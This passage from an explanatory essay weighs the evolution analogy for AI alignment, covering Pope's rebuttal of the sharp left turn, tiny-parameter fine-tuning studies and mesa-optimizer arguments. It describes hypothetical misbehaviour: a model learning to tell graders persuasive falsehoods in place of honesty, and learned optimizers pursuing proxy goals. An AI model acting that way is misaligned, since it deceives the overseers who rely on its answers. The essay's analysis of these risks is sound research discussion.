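The word "only" in the second step is also too strong. A genome can specify behavior and rewards together, as it did for Ackley and Littman's simulated agents. The genome that gives deer mice their way of digging burrows could also make food and warmth rewarding.

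Innate behavior can influence an animal's values even when it encodes none, because it affects what the animal experiences. Suppose one chick hatches with a tendency to stay close to its mother and another with a tendency to wander off alone. Both find grain rewarding. The first learns to value the places where its mother feeds, and the second learns to value the places where it happens to find grain. The genome has influenced what each chick learns from without changing the reward.

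Pope leaves some room for this, since he writes that evolution applies "very little" direct optimization to the brain's connections rather than none. His conclusion holds if experience supplies much of the content of human values. The experiments are consistent with that premise but do not test it, because none of them gave a genome a fixed number of bits to divide between behavior and rewards and then measured what the adult agents pursued.

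### Writing the weights and specifying the goal

Ordinary training can adjust every parameter of an AI system, but developers must also specify what the weights should achieve. They do this with a training objective, examples, written principles, and often a reward model, which is a second network that learns from human judgments how to score the AI's answers. This specification can be poor even when training can write a great deal of information into the weights.

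Suppose developers want an honest assistant, and graders score 1,000 of its answers. The graders approve the honest answers but also approve 50 persuasive falsehoods. Gradient descent will fit all of these scores, including the 50 mistakes. A rule of saying what the graders will believe fits the scores better than a rule of being honest. Adjusting billions of weights does not help here, and may even let the network learn the graders' errors more exactly.

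| | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process changes | The genome, at most 6 × 10⁹ bits | The weights, about 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits for 7.6 billion weights at 16 bits each |
| What it selects for | Reproduction | Accurate prediction of text, then high scores from graders, reward models or automatic checks |
| Who chooses the learner's experiences | Mostly nobody | Mostly the developers |
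| Whether anyone can correct the rewards midway | No | Yes |

Some feedback in AI training, such as a program marking an answer right or wrong, carries at most one bit of information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses about one bit per attempt as a rule of thumb for reinforcement learning. Natural selection provides similarly little information. If half of each generation survives to breed, the simplest estimate is about one bit per generation, though sexual reproduction can raise this. AI training makes up for sparse scores with far more attempts, and it usually begins with text prediction, which provides a correct answer for every word.

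Unlike evolution, developers can also write down what they want after the AI has learned the relevant concepts. A 10,000-word document is roughly 480,000 bits of plain text, and a model trained on enough human writing can interpret words such as "honest" in it. This supports Pope's claim that developers have better access to an AI's concepts than evolution had to a person's. The AI may still not adopt the document's goals, because a model can understand a value without acting on it.

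### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

Recent work on fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, shows how little of a network has to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, to solve school math problems. They replaced each table of weights W with

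W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from W and capture its strongest patterns, and the P's are fixed tables of random numbers. Training changes only the v's, and many weight tables can share the same v's.

| Numbers trained | Correct answers after reinforcement learning | Correct answers after copying worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

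At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. On six math tests, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87 percent of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning did better than training on worked solutions because its scores separate what matters from what does not. A model that copies worked solutions also has to absorb their incidental wording.

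Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that small updates also work for programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a larger update by reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny one to imitate the resulting model and rounded each of its numbers to one of five levels. The tiny updates kept 84 to 97 percent of the imitated model's accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

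Olmo3-32B, a model trained only to predict text, already contained most of the information needed to solve school math problems. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to a model's weights. With Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits got 72.2 percent of the problems right. Without such programs, the three models tested got between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. No method tried got more than 1.1 percent when starting from a smaller Olmo3 model with random weights. In the genome analogy, the short program corresponds to the genome and the trained model to a very large decoder.

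These results weaken the contrast between a small genome and a training process that adjusts every parameter, because a small signal can redirect a large system that already has the relevant abilities. Byrnes similarly describes a brain in which a small part steers a large part that learns. But a newborn has no equivalent of a model trained on a large share of human writing.

The results do not show that 26 bytes are enough to specify an AI's values. The 13 numbers are the result of training and do not include everything that guided it. In that run, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 scores from a program that compared its answers with the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish the capacity used in a search from the size of what it finds. Someone also had to decide what counted as correct, which is much harder when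 the model is being trained to be kind than when it is learning arithmetic.

The learning may also have been shallow. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because they had seen similar problems before. Nobody in these studies tested whether a tiny update could change what a model pursues in unfamiliar situations. If it can, an accidental update of the same size might have as large an effect.

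### Two ways to match evolution with training

Pope's main reason for the final step, given in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that each person learns afresh, so ancestral and modern people result from separate training runs on different data. The worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently once its surroundings change. On this view, differences between ancestral and modern people are not evidence for that worry, because no one was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

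The "sharp left turn" in the title is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that outpaces efforts to control it. Pope thinks humans went through such a jump when culture let them pass on what they had learned. According to Pope, AI developers would repeat this jump for the same reasons only if they built an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, gave it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without intervention. The billion figure assumes that a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times per generation. He notes that one well-known method with nested loops used only 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer loop, and that later researchers got similar results after removing most of the inner loop.

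*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that Pope argues evolution supports nobody's prediction about AI, including his own side's.

Critics propose a different mapping. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its context window (the text it can consider at one time) without any change to its weights. Training could then correspond to evolution, and learning within the context window could correspond to learning during an animal's lifetime.

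| In nature | In Pope's mapping | In the rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Researchers' search for better training methods | Gradient descent |
| Genome | Training code | Trained weights |
| Learning during a lifetime | Gradient descent | Learning within a context window |
| What learning leaves in the brain | Trained weights | The text so far and the activity it causes in the network |

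The rival mapping makes Pope's three conditions look less far-fetched, because a model that reasons at length before anyone scores its answer is also working without intervention. But the experiments of Morris and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pope's estimate for a human generation is about 300,000 times as many steps, although a token is not the same as a learning update. AI agents that work for days between scores would narrow this gap.

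Under the rival mapping, an important difference is that trained weights are very different from a compressed genome. A language model begins each conversation with a language, a great deal of knowledge and many habits, so it resembles an animal born with most of its adult abilities. What it learns during the conversation therefore determines less of its behavior. This could change if models carried large amounts of learning from one task to the next.

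The better mapping depends on where an AI's goals come from. If they form mainly while gradient descent changes the weights, a person's upbringing is the closer parallel, and Pope considers lifetime learning far more informative than evolution. But a learner can also come to pursue something other than its reward within one lifetime, like the chick that still ran to the blue bowl when the grain was gone. So rejecting evolution as evidence doesn't settle whether an AI will value what its training rewarded or something that merely accompanied it.

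*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* questions whether humans seriously departed from genetic fitness, since human intelligence greatly increased the number of human genes in the world. It also argues that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of earlier civilizations that died out. But humans are the only species known to have built a civilization, and we could not examine the record if our own lineage had failed. The argument is also about results rather than motives, and a population can grow for thousands of years while hardly anyone in it aims to spread their genes.

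### Compression and learned optimizers

The best-known argument that compression could produce new goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal objective. Doing well on a varied task can require a different response in each of a huge number of situations. A list of those responses is long, but a search procedure and a goal are short and can work out each response as needed. Training that favors simple solutions may therefore favor mesa-optimizers.

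Similarly, in the hungry-thirsty world, a reward function took far fewer bits to specify than a list of actions. Human evolution also fits the argument, since the genome could not encode what to do in every situation and instead encoded a brain that plans.

However, a compact goal is not necessarily the right one. A young animal can detect sweetness and pain much more easily than genetic fitness. Making sweetness rewarding takes little space in the genome and works well where sweet foods are ripe fruit and honey, so compression favors this crude proxy for fitness.

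Other pressures work against learned optimizers. Search takes time, so if training penalizes slow answers, it may favor ready-made rules of thumb. Search may also need more weights than the argument suggests, because an ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per pass and so needs a separate set for every round of a search. This matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it reuses the same weights for each token. There is little evidence on either side. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of their work, Hubinger and colleagues say they chose to present theoretical considerations.

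### General solutions and crude proxies

A bottleneck can lead to a solution that works more widely or to a proxy that later fails. The mathematics of generalization helps explain how it can do both. Leaving out some smaller terms, the bound that Zhu and colleagues use implies that an update's accuracy on new problems is very unlikely to fall below its training accuracy by more than about

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

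where C is the number of bits in the compressed update and m is the number of training problems. With 450,000 problems, an update of 5,000 bits can lose about 6 percentage points. For an update of 500,000 bits the limit is 62 points, which is practically no guarantee.

But the guarantee holds only if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems. A taste for sweetness would work well for more meals from the ancestral environment, but it fails in a supermarket, where the connection between sweetness and good nutrition has changed. Compression protects against memorizing particular cases, but not against learning a simple rule that is reliable throughout training and unreliable afterward.

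In the cheetah experiment of Shuvaev and colleagues, compression seemed to help, because the normal gait it favored also suited stronger gravity. In the sweetness example, the simple solution fails. Whether compression helps depends on which solutions are short for the particular decoder and on whether the world later changes in a way that separates the proxy from the goal, and the size of the bottleneck does not determine the outcome.

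Two reasons for pessimism about AI rest on conflicting assumptions about how strongly training favors simplicity. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that gradient descent has too little pressure toward simplicity, so an AI will learn patterns of friendly behavior instead of friendliness. Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires enough of that pressure to favor a compact optimizer over a collection of patterns. Both could be partly right about different parts of one system, but evidence that training strongly favors simple solutions would support Hubinger and colleagues' argument and weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's.

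### Gradient descent's own preference for simplicity

If gradient descent also favors simple solutions, an AI's lack of a genome may matter less than either side assumes. Pope says gradient descent already has very strong simplicity biases, and Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all training methods to have some simplicity bias. The low intrinsic dimension of many tasks is consistent with such a bias.

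Ordinary training may not find a compact solution even when one exists. In the math experiments by Zhu and colleagues, tiny updates trained to imitate a larger model achieved about 10 percent more reward than tiny updates trained directly. A less restricted search had made the compact solution easier to find. The CPPN skull experiments also support this, since gradient descent produced only fractured copies of an orderly original.

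The results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues also suggest that compactness depends on the kind of training. Before further training, SmolLM3, a small language model, reached its best math score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further on various tasks, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no improvement. But that training included the practice problems for the same math test, which could explain part of the change. These figures are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

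"Simple" means different things for a genome and a network, because the length of a description depends on the decoder. Biological development may need little genetic information to produce genuine friendship, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because mammals already had circuits for caring about their young. In a language model, the simplest solution depends on its architecture and on what it has learned from text. It might be a general concept of friendliness that the model applies to itself, or a set of habits for sounding friendly. Gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions makes it more like evolution only if the same solutions are simple for both.

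### What the bottleneck experiments cannot settle

The success of g-networks shows what a small genome can express, but not that natural selection could have written complex values into the genome, because Shuvaev and colleagues relied on gradient descent and Lamarckian transfer. Natural selection may be unable to find a genome that specifies such values, even if one exists, just as simulated evolution failed to find solutions in the parity experiments with HyperNEAT.

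The experiments are also weak evidence that evolution could not have specified values directly. The experimenters fixed the rewards outside the genome, so no genome had to make a learned concept rewarding. People inherited a taste for sugar instead of a desire for descendants, but an agent in these experiments could not inherit a motive that differed from the measure of success.

The compression ratios found for digits and video games also do not apply to friendship or honesty. Even networks that classify small photographs were much harder to compress than networks that classify digits. Nobody has measured how many bits it would take to specify a social motive, and the number would depend on which signals the brain already provides.

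A more direct experiment would separate a goal from its proxy. Researchers could use gradient descent to train simulated animals in a world where food always lies beside a lamp, giving some animals a compressed genome and leaving every weight free to change in the others. They would then move the lamps away from the food and record which the animals approached. They could repeat this with natural selection in place of gradient descent, inherited rewards in place of inherited weights, and genomes of several sizes. The results would show whether smaller genomes made the animals more likely to approach the food, which is the goal, or the lamp, which is its proxy.
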